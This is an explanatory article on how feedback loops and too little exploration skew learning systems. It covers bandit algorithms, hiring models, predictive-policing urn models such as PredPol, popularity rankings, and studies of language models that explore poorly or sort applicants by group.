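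Correct Bayesian updating removes the bias from the average belief, but most learners still end up with estimates below the true average. Suppose that half of all new options succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%. Bayesian learners who know this drop an option once they expect it to succeed less than half the time. Five in six eventually drop their option, with a final estimate of 48%. The rest continue and become sure that theirs succeeds 60% of the time. The mean of these estimates is 50%, the true average, even though five in six are below it.

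The strength of the effect on human choices is less clear. Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that some experiments on learning from experience found it important and others found it weak.

### How much exploration is enough

The remedy is to keep trying options that do not currently look best. Suppose that in round n the learner tries a dropped option with probability ε(n), independently of earlier rounds. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas imply that, with probability one, it tries the option infinitely often if the sum ε(1) + ε(2) + ε(3) + ... is infinite, and only finitely often if the sum is finite.

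If the learner tries an option with probability ε(n) = 1/n in each round n from round 2 onwards, the chance of no trial up to round N is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × (N − 1)/N = 1/N, which tends to zero. The same argument works from any later starting round, so the learner never stops trying the option. If ε(n) = 1/n² instead, the corresponding product tends to one half, so in half of all runs the learner never tries the option again.

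With endless trials, the observed average converges to the true 60% and the learner returns to the better option in every run, but this may take a very long time. At a rate of 1/n, a million rounds contain about 13 trials, and 13 trials of a 60% option produce more failures than successes 23% of the time. An exploration schedule can therefore satisfy the mathematical condition and still leave a system on the worse option for as long as it is in use.

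Faster exploration loses more successes when the learner was right to drop the option. Suppose the learner's current option succeeds 50% of the time and the dropped one 40%. Over a million rounds, trying the dropped option 1% of the time loses about 1,000 successes, while trying it with probability 1/t in round t loses one or two. If the dropped option instead succeeds 60% of the time, never returning to it loses about 100,000. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms try to allocate trials better by adding a bonus to each option's observed average and choosing the option with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The bonus grows while an option goes untried, so every option eventually gets another chance, and options with little evidence get theirs soonest.

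When each trial involves a person, exploring can harm people as well as reduce the number of successes. A doctor who explores gives a patient the treatment that currently looks worse, mainly to benefit later patients. A lender that explores grants loans it expects to go bad, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. But a system that never explores also harms the people it would have accepted had it known more about them. They are harder to find because nobody records what they would have done.

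### Rejected applicants leave no results

Statisticians call this gap in lending and hiring data the selective labels problem, and police records have a similar gap. Some ways of preparing the data make the problem worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) reports that one common approach to building hiring software counts every applicant who got no interview as someone the firm would not have hired. The software then uses each rejection as evidence for rejecting similar people.

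Li and colleagues studied the effect of exploration using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. The researchers trained two models on applicants from 2016 and 2017, then let each choose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. After every 100 applicants, the models learned from the outcomes of their choices. The supervised model picked the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired. The exploring model, a form of upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, added a bonus to the scores of applicants whose characteristics were unusual in its training data.

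| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models greatly improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but the supervised model interviewed less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. The exploring model interviewed far more of them, but its hiring rate was five points lower than the supervised model's, so what it learned by exploring did not make up for the lost hires within these 16 months. Li and colleagues had expected exploration to bring little gain where the initial data are rich and applicants' quality is stable. In their simulation where applicants' quality changed over time, exploring models learned about the changes more effectively.

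The company never used either model, and the evaluation has its own selective labels problem. When a model chose an applicant whom recruiters had rejected, the researchers inferred the outcome from similar applicants who did get interviews. This works only if recruiters did not spot weaknesses that are missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better later than those who got past lenient ones, which supports the assumption.

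The models also learned only from applicants whom recruiters had chosen to interview. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from five. In live use it would have learned from all 50, so its uncertainty, and with it the bonus, would have shrunk faster. The 24.3% figure may therefore overstate how many such applicants it would have kept interviewing.

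### When variety makes exploration unnecessary

Deliberate exploration may be wasteful if the cases differ enough. Each case has characteristics, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, that help predict how well each option will do. A greedy algorithm always chooses the option that currently looks best for the case at hand. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani and Bayati (2017) proved that with two options, a greedy algorithm's losses grow as slowly as any algorithm's can, up to a constant factor, if the characteristics satisfy a condition called covariate diversity.

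Roughly, each option must look best for some share of cases, however wrong the current estimates are, and those cases must vary in every characteristic that matters. A treatment that looks poor for most patients then still gets tried on the patients for whom it looks good. The model assumes that each characteristic has the same effect for everyone, so the results from these patients also correct its estimates for the others.

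The condition fails if an option can look worse for every case at once. This happens with the safe and new options above, where all cases are identical. It can also happen in lending, if a model marks down a whole group so heavily that no member qualifies. A greedy learner may still succeed by luck without the condition, as it does in a third of runs with the safe and new options. Bastani and Bayati therefore proposed an algorithm called Greedy-First, which uses the observed cases and results to decide whether to stay greedy or start exploring. In their simulations, it outperformed UCB and other algorithms that always explore.

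### Do language models explore enough?

A language model can act as the learner if its prompt contains the results of its earlier choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B a problem with the same odds as the example above. In each of 50 rounds, the model passed an arithmetic question to one of two other agents, one of which was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt listed both agents' results so far and included a note that a rarely tried agent might be underexplored. Over 30 runs, each model tended to give nearly all its questions in a run to one agent, often the worse one.

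Qwen often stuck with agent A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time. Early luck probably doesn't fully explain this. A fixed preference for the first name on the list would produce the same pattern, and would make every copy of the model err in the same direction.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could follow an exploration rule when choosing between agents that were right 60% and 40% of the time. It could act on UCB scores but could not reliably calculate them. Without the rule, it chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores.

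Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 through 200 runs of 100 choices between two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. At temperature 0, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one at least 95% of the time, so their rigidity did little harm when the gap was large. Raising the temperature did not substitute well for exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini's share of correct choices fell from 98% to 65%. The models had to answer with a single character and could not reason first, so these results may not apply to models that can.

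Other evidence suggests that models can explore well if the options' names mean nothing. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on choices among three options. When the labels were random strings, the models generally explored about as much as a standard UCB algorithm. Misleading labels changed this drastically. When the worst option was labeled "Highest" in a clothing recommendation task, OLMo 3.1 chose it on every turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resisted that label much better, but was still misled by labels that drew on its knowledge of clothes. Each option's reward never varied in these comparisons, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. The models' bad choices therefore came from a failure to explore rather than from unlucky results.

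Models that reason at length may discuss exploring but fail to do it. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose successive batches of experiments on seven datasets, including proteins and catalysts. The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet mostly chose candidates close to those they had already tested. They also overreacted to new results, especially to the first batch. Removing the history of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that this history keeps the models near their starting point.

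Training may add to the problem by making models explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B explored 28.5% of a set of checkpoints in its environment when it had no task. After reinforcement learning on specific tasks, it explored 18.8%. In a related effect, models that learn from their own answers lose the rare ones.

Early success can keep a learner from trying alternatives as effectively as early failure can. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill 40 jobs in an invented city with applicants from four invented villages. Villagers were equally good at every job, and in the main experiment 90% of hires succeeded. A model that happened to hire a lawyer from the village of Tufa usually saw a success and had little reason to try lawyers from other villages. Over 30 runs,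 models sorted villages into separate kinds of work more strongly than human participants did, and newer and larger models did so more than older ones. When only 10% of hires succeeded, most models sorted less, because failures led them to try other villages.

Since the villages were equally able, this sorting did not reduce the number of successful hires. The goal of maximising successful hires therefore does not discourage sorting, even though whole groups lose access to certain jobs. Asking the models to be fair reduced the sorting only somewhat. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time a model hired from the same village for the same kind of job, reduced sorting in most models to below the level that random hiring would produce. Wu and colleagues note that such a bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if groups did differ in their success rates, for instance because of education.

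## Predictive policing

As with loans and hiring, what police discover depends on where they choose to look. Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crime will occur, and departments send patrols there. Critics warn that if the software then learns from what the patrols find, it will keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true pattern of crime. Whether that happens depends heavily on who reports the crimes in the data.

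Much of the debate concerns PredPol, an American program whose algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its forecast of the crime rate in an area at time t as

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum is over past recorded crimes in the area, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the forecast by an amount that decays at rate ω and adds up to θ expected crimes over time. The formula doesn't use race or income, but it treats crime records as if they were the crimes themselves, so an area that police watch more closely gets a higher forecast.

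### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published PredPol algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

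In that result, the algorithm reproduced a skewed record without any feedback. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by raising the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and giving it the enlarged record. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted places grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption. Because the loop started from an already skewed record, the simulation shows that feedback can amplify an existing imbalance, but not whether chance alone could create one.

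### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues answered that question by modeling patrols as draws from an urn. A single officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, labeled by area. Each day the officer visits an area with probability equal to its share of the balls. If the officer discovers a crime there, a ball for that area is added to the urn. The model assumes at first that residents report no crimes and that the officer discovers crime in each area at its true rate. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

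If both areas have the same crime rate, this model is a Pólya urn that doesn't change on days when the officer finds nothing. A's share of patrols converges to a random value with a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of incidents on record in the two areas at the start. This is true path dependence, because two cities with identical crime rates and identical starting records can end up with permanently different patrol allocations.

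In Oakland's records, the two areas with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn model started from these counts, the first area would stay ahead even if both areas had equal crime rates from then on. Its share would settle within about three percentage points of 62% in 95% of runs, because chance has little effect when the starting counts are this large.

Unequal crime rates change the outcome completely. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If A's share of the balls is x, the next ball belongs to A with probability

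0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)),

which is below x whenever both areas have balls. The drift always favours B, so B eventually gets all the patrols, whatever happened early on. A has 48% of the crime and ends up with no patrols, so the process has a single limit that is wrong.

But convergence is extremely slow. The ratio of A's balls to B's shrinks as n^(−1/11), where n is the number of incidents on record in B, so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many incidents. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, A still leads in about a fifth of runs after a million incidents. All of Los Angeles produces about 180,000 crime reports a year (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). Over any realistic period, early luck would therefore determine which area got more patrols, even though it has no effect on the limit.

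The wider the gap in crime rates between two areas, the faster the busier area's share of recorded incidents grows. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two areas of Oakland. At those rates, the ratio of the quieter area's recorded incidents to the busier area's halves each time the busier area's record grows 19-fold.

### What forgetting does to the urn

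PredPol gives old crimes less weight, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. They ran 1,000 urns for 1,000 simulated days, starting from Oakland's actual counts. When the record included only crimes that police discovered, the runs converged towards sending every patrol to the busier area. The researchers report similar results without the removals.

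In theory, forgetting should make the process much faster. If an urn gains at most 3.69 balls a day on average and loses 1% of its balls each day, it levels off at around 370 balls. Because the total stops growing, new incidents keep their influence, and the ratio between the two areas halves about every 300 days. Without forgetting, each halving would take more incidents than the last.

Forgetting also makes the final outcome depend partly on chance. At discovery rates of 10% and 11%, an urn with the same removals holds only about ten balls. A standard formula from population genetics implies that, from an even start, the area with less crime would end up with all the patrols in nearly four out of ten runs. This would take about two years on average and would be permanent.

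The rule for choosing where to patrol also matters. In Ensign's model, the officer picks an area at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, whereas PredPol flagged the places with the highest forecasts. Suppose the officer instead always visits the area with more incidents on record, and only police discoveries count. An area that starts with 609 incidents then gets every patrol for as long as those incidents stay on record, even if the area with 379 now has far more crime.

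### When residents report crimes too

Residents also report crimes, and most of their calls do not depend on where police happened to be that day. Let d be the rate at which a visiting officer discovers incidents in an area and r the rate at which residents report them. The weights of the two kinds of incident, w_d and w_r, add up to one. The urn then gains, on average:

| Where the officer goes | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
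|---|---|---|
| A | w_d d_A + w_r r_A | w_r r_B |
| B | w_r r_A | w_d d_B + w_r r_B |

The urn can settle only where A's share of new balls equals its share x of the balls already there. In the Oakland example, Ensign and colleagues gave both kinds of incident equal weight and assumed that police and residents each record crime at its true rate. The condition becomes

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0,

and its positive solution is about 0.599. The busier area gets 60% of patrols in every run, when it should get 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%.

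Reports thus remove the path dependence, because neither area can vanish from the record and the drift has only one stable point. They also move the urn toward that point quickly, halving the remaining distance each time the record grows 2.8-fold. But the point is still slightly wrong, because extra patrols in the busier area add extra balls for it.

The size of the error depends on how many incidents police discover themselves. Around 80% of reports of crime come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The next table applies that 6% to the urn. Its last column compares Oakland's busiest area with an area that Ensign and colleagues chose at random, which has an estimated 2.36 drug incidents a day.

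| Incidents on record | Busiest area's patrols, against the second busiest | Busiest area's patrols, against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| Police discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports, equal weights | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Discoveries make up 6% of the record | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |

At 6%, the error from feedback is under one percentage point. But the first row may be closer to the truth for crimes such as drug possession, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is also small when areas have similar crime rates, but then a forecast is of little use.

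### Discarding some of what patrols find

The number of crimes that police discover in an area depends on how much crime there is and how often they go there. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of how often police visit by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If police spend 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, the method keeps 10% of the incidents they discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B.

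In the urn, A receives a share x of visits and the record keeps a share 1 − x of what police find there. For B the two figures swap places. With crime rates a and b, the expected additions are

x × a × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × b × x for B.

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the current mix. The mix therefore drifts toward a single stable point, the correct share of patrols, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the record.

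Survey statisticians have long used the same principle. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for unequal chances of being sampled by weighting each response by one over that person's probability of inclusion. Weights of 1/0.9 for A and 1/0.1 for B are in the ratio one to nine, the same as keeping 10% of incidents from A and 90% from B. Weighting uses all the data, but discarding has the practical advantage that a department can filter the software's input without access to its code.

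When the record includes residents' reports, only the police discoveries need this filter. Each area's additions then equal its true crime rate times the same factor, w_r + w_d x(1 − x). Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from whichever area police did not visit, but by this calculation that step is unnecessary.

In their 1,000 urn runs, the corrected version appeared to converge to the right shares, with and without reports. They then tested the correction on PredPol itself. Each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the officer went to one of two areas, chosen with probability proportional to its forecast. They ran this year-long simulation 300 times. Without the correction, patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not approach the correct values, and adding many reports did not fix this. With the correction, the shares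 still fluctuated, but around the correct values. A year is too short to tell whether the uncorrected runs would have kept differing from one another.

The correction works poorly when patrols are already very unequal. If A gets 99% of them, the filter discards about 98% of all discoveries, so the urn updates slowly. If B gets none, there is no data from B to correct with, and only exploration can help.

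The filter also relies on police finding crime at the true rate wherever they go, and on residents reporting it equally everywhere. Officers may look harder in places the software has flagged, and the filter would not remove the resulting increase in discoveries per visit. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work if reports are skewed.

### Which crimes the software learned from

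PredPol's makers replied that critics had tested the wrong data. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company said it used no data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, likewise said that it relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. If so, the Oakland simulation describes a use of the algorithm that PredPol did not offer, and the case in which the data contain only crimes discovered by police does not apply.

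Other systems did use data that police activity creates. Akpinar and colleagues note that a model in Shreveport, Louisiana, used data on recent juvenile arrests and on where people on probation or parole lived. Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people likely to be involved in violence drew partly on arrest data, according to Lum and Isaac.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, argued in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that residents' reports are uneven too, so software that learns from them will at best reproduce the bias.

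Akpinar and colleagues tested this using survey data from Bogotá, where the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They simulated six years of crime, kept only the reported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of them. Each day, the model flagged the 50 squares of a one-kilometre grid that it rated most dangerous. Over 50 runs, the district of Usaquén, with a reporting rate of 13%, got only about 20% as many flagged squares as its true crime warranted, while Kennedy, with a rate of 28%, got 126%. In another low-reporting district, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

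Patrols did not affect the data in this simulation, so none of the error came from feedback. More data of the same kind would not remove the error. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave most districts roughly the right number of flagged squares, but often flagged the wrong squares, because it raised every forecast in a district by the same factor.

Feedback can still make such an error harder to notice. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but 13% of crimes are reported in the first and 28% in the second. An urn that learns from reports alone sends 32% of patrols to the first area instead of half. Adding police discoveries without the correction leaves that share at 32%, because officers find crimes in proportion to their visits. Their records therefore seem to confirm the reports. With the correction, both areas would contribute discoveries equally, which would pull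 the share back towards half.

It is not obvious which communities unequal reporting favours. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44% of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other pairings. Poorer neighbourhoods did not consistently report less.

### Simulated cities and field trials

Real crime also moves around, which the two-area urn ignores. Semsar, Waters and colleagues ran PredPol and two simpler methods that map where past crimes cluster through 300 days of Baltimore's crime records in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026). They tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

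PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, but its patrols grew more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight. With the simpler method, patrols grew more unequal in six settings when it used one month of data and in three when it used a year. PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it covered all crimes. Shifts in reported crime sometimes temporarily reversed the trend, so the amplification was less steady than in Ensign's urn.

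These simulations treat the police database as a complete list of crimes and assume that patrols do not deter crime. Semsar and colleagues also averaged 20 runs for each setting. Averaging is sensible for measuring a general tendency, but it hides the differences between runs that path dependence would produce.

Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapman and colleagues that comes closer to isolating chance. Chapman's team ran PredPol on synthetic crimes spread at random over a city and sent police to the ten top-ranked regions. Hotspots formed within 48 simulated days, although no region was more dangerous than another. None formed when the team removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that the limit of ten regions may have contributed, because it left some regions without police however similar the forecasts were.

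The main field evidence comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three police divisions gave officers a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm of the PredPol type drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew it on the others. Officers did not know which of the two had drawn their map. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

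Brantingham and colleagues, whom Akpinar and colleagues describe as affiliated with PredPol, compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but there was also more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

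This is useful evidence against the specific fear that the algorithm would make arrests more racially skewed than analysts' maps already did. It provides little evidence about lock-in, because both kinds of day took place in the same divisions. Whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence later maps of both kinds, so any feedback would affect both sides of the comparison. Analysts may also have had the same biases as the algorithm, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were biased overall. They warn that the results might not hold for software that learns from arrests or from crimes that police have more discretion over.

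Patrols can also create negative feedback by deterring crime, since fewer crimes lead to fewer reports and a lower forecast for the area. In Los Angeles, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime research, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

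A trial in Pittsburgh gives more direct evidence of how much crime patrols discover. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the researchers favoured offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in chronic ones, while about 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. With so few arrests, patrols of this kind would add little to the record, and the feedback in Ensign's first urn would be very weak.

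No study discussed here demonstrates lock-in in a deployed policing system. That would require evidence that patrols stayed in a place because of earlier patrols rather than persistent crime. The Markup (2021) reported that independent reviews were rare because the companies had not released their raw data. The simulations make lock-in plausible where software learns mainly from arrests or police stops. Unequal reporting looks like the larger problem where the software learns from victims' reports.

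### Systems and rules in 2026

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but police forces still use predictive tools. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, distinguishes forecasts about places from forecasts about people. It calls the approach promising if departments check that their tools work and add safeguards.

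Some newer American systems choose whom to stop. The US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence plate reader data for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over (Laperruque 2026, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*). In September 2026, Techdirt reported on its *predictive policing* page, citing a 404 Media investigation, that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. If such a system learned from the results of its stops, it would be much closer to Ensign's first urn than a burglary forecast is, because victims report burglaries but not the contents of cars that police never searched.

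Britain is building a national system to forecast where crime will happen. UKRI, the government's research funding body, sets out its plan for an integrated crime map by 2030 in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* The map would track and predict concentrations of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour. It could raise different problems for theft and knife crime, because victims report many thefts, while police find many knives by searching people.

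Legal limits on predictive policing are patchy. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In the United States, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, but rules nationally lag behind police use of AI, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026).

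In November 2026, the British government announced a new watchdog for police technology in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog would cover current and future technologies, and could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using one. Police technologies would also need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The campaign group Liberty also wants continuous monitoring, according to its *Demand Limits on Police AI*. Testing before launch is not enough for a system that learns from its own results, because patrols can become more unequal as it learns.

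## Recommenders and popularity rankings

A popularity ranking directs attention much as a crime forecast directs patrols. A website sorts its items by past clicks, and visitors look mainly at the top of the list, so the items there get more clicks, which the site uses to sort the list again. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) gives the examples of Reddit, which used to order comments by upvotes, and Google Scholar, which used to order articles by citations. If a site also shows how many people chose each item, visitors may copy one another, and a popular item can gain clicks because others chose it as well as because of its place on the list.

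### Appeal, position and popularity

An urn can represent the whole loop. Each click adds a ball of the clicked item's colour, and the next click goes to item i with probability proportional to

qᵢ × vᵢ × kᵢ^β.

Here qᵢ is the item's appeal, vᵢ is the attention its current position attracts, and kᵢ is its number of clicks so far. The exponent β measures how strongly visitors favour what others chose, and at β = 0 they ignore others' choices.

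In the simplest case, there are two items, A and B, and position has no effect. If A has R times as many clicks as B, the odds that the next click goes to A are (q_A/q_B) × R^β. R stops drifting when it equals these odds, which for β below 1 happens at R = (q_A/q_B)^(1/(1−β)). Popularity then exaggerates A's advantage, but by the same amount in every run. At β = 1, the more appealing item's share tends to 100%, and above 1 either item can gain a monopoly.

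Position can create a second limit even when β is 0. Suppose A is 1.5 times as appealing as B, but the top slot gets twice the attention of the slot below. If B is on top, it receives 2 clicks for every 1.5 that A receives, so it tends to stay there. B can keep the top slot permanently whenever the ratio of attention between the slots exceeds the ratio of appeal between the items.

| Strength of popularity feedback (β) | A's long-run share if position has no effect | A's long-run share if the top slot gets double attention |
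|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% or 43% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% or 36% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 99.6% or 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% or 0% |
| 2 | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% |

As β approaches 1, the shares also take longer to settle. At β = 0.8, the total number of clicks must grow 32-fold to halve a small deviation from the limit.

How often the worse item wins depends on the early clicks. Suppose a site ranks two links, A and B, by their number of clicks. Each visitor has an 80% chance of reading the top link and, independently, a 40% chance of reading the lower one. Visitors who read A click on it 60% of the time, and those who read B click on it 40% of the time, regardless of the link's popularity. If both links start with no clicks and the site breaks ties at random, B, the worse link, ends up on top permanently in about 19% of runs.

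Analytis and colleagues proved that the rankings of longer lists also eventually stop changing. In their model, the better of any two links gains clicks faster whenever it ranks higher. Its lead is then a random walk with an upward drift, which has at least some fixed probability of never returning to zero. The better link gets this chance of keeping the lead permanently each time it regains it, so the two can't keep swapping places forever. But if ten links differ in relevance by less than 25%, and each position gets at least 1.25 times the attention of the one below, any of the 3,628,800 possible orders can become permanent.

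### Music Lab

A real market has only one history, so nobody can see how its hits would have fared in another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created a music market with several parallel histories. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from a website for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw nothing about other people's choices, and a tenth to each of eight "worlds". People in a world saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, and all counts started at zero.

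Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, every participant saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. In the second, the site listed the songs in a single column, sorted by downloads for participants in the eight worlds and shuffled for the independent group.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two songs, scaled to run from 0 (all songs equal) to 1. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in each song's market share across all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged over the songs. Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody, so they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and used the differences between halves as a baseline.

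In both experiments, Salganik and colleagues found that all eight worlds had more inequality than the independent group, and that unpredictability was above the baseline. Both measures were higher in the second experiment, where the site sorted the songs. They measured a song's quality by its share in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

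The comparison between worlds is unusually free of confounding, because the worlds differed only by chance. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, because the layout and the participants changed along with the sorting. Participants were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% female in the second, which recruited from other parts of the same website. The second experiment also cannot separate the effect of position from that of the download counts, since its worlds had both and its independent group had neither.

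It is also unclear whether the differences would have lasted. Each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. Both measures were fairly stable by the end, and the researchers inferred that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. But slowly shrinking differences could also look stable over so few downloads. If popularity feedback had a strength of β = 0.8, a deviation would shrink by only 13% each time the number of downloads doubled.

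In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later study of 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the result to new participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. This fits the urn with positions, in which a bad start can be permanent for an item of middling appeal, but not for one appealing enough to overcome its disadvantage in attention.

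### When a false lead lasts

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how a better option can overtake a more popular one. Many people may follow the majority while a substantial number still choose the better option. Their choices narrow the gap in popularity, which weakens the majority's influence on later choosers, and this can continue until the better option leads.

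He tested this with seven questions, mostly on matters of taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred. For each question, 3,500 participants saw running totals in which he had given the less attractive option a false head start of about 110 votes to 10. The more attractive option still won every time. A smaller experiment might have missed the recovery, because even if 60% of newcomers had chosen the more attractive option, erasing a lead of 100 would have taken about 500 votes.

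Other experiments did produce lasting majorities for the less appealing option. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, trace the difference to what happens when an option just passes 50%. Some people respond gradually to an option's popularity, while others care only about which option is ahead. The second kind of response makes the probability of choosing an option jump as it takes the lead. Let M be the size of that jump. Let d be the less appealing option's disadvantage when the two are equally popular, so that people would then choose it with probability (1 − d)/2. Once it is barely ahead, that probability becomes

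(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 1/2 + (M − d)/2.

If M is larger than d, this is above one half. The drift is then upward just above 50%, so there must be a stable point where the less appealing option has a majority.

That majority can be small. For example, if d is 0.1, M is 0.2, and popularity has no other effect, the less appealing option settles at 55% if it holds the lead and at 35% if it does not. In a common model where influence grows smoothly with popularity, lock-in instead requires very strong influence, and the winner ends up with a share close to 100%.

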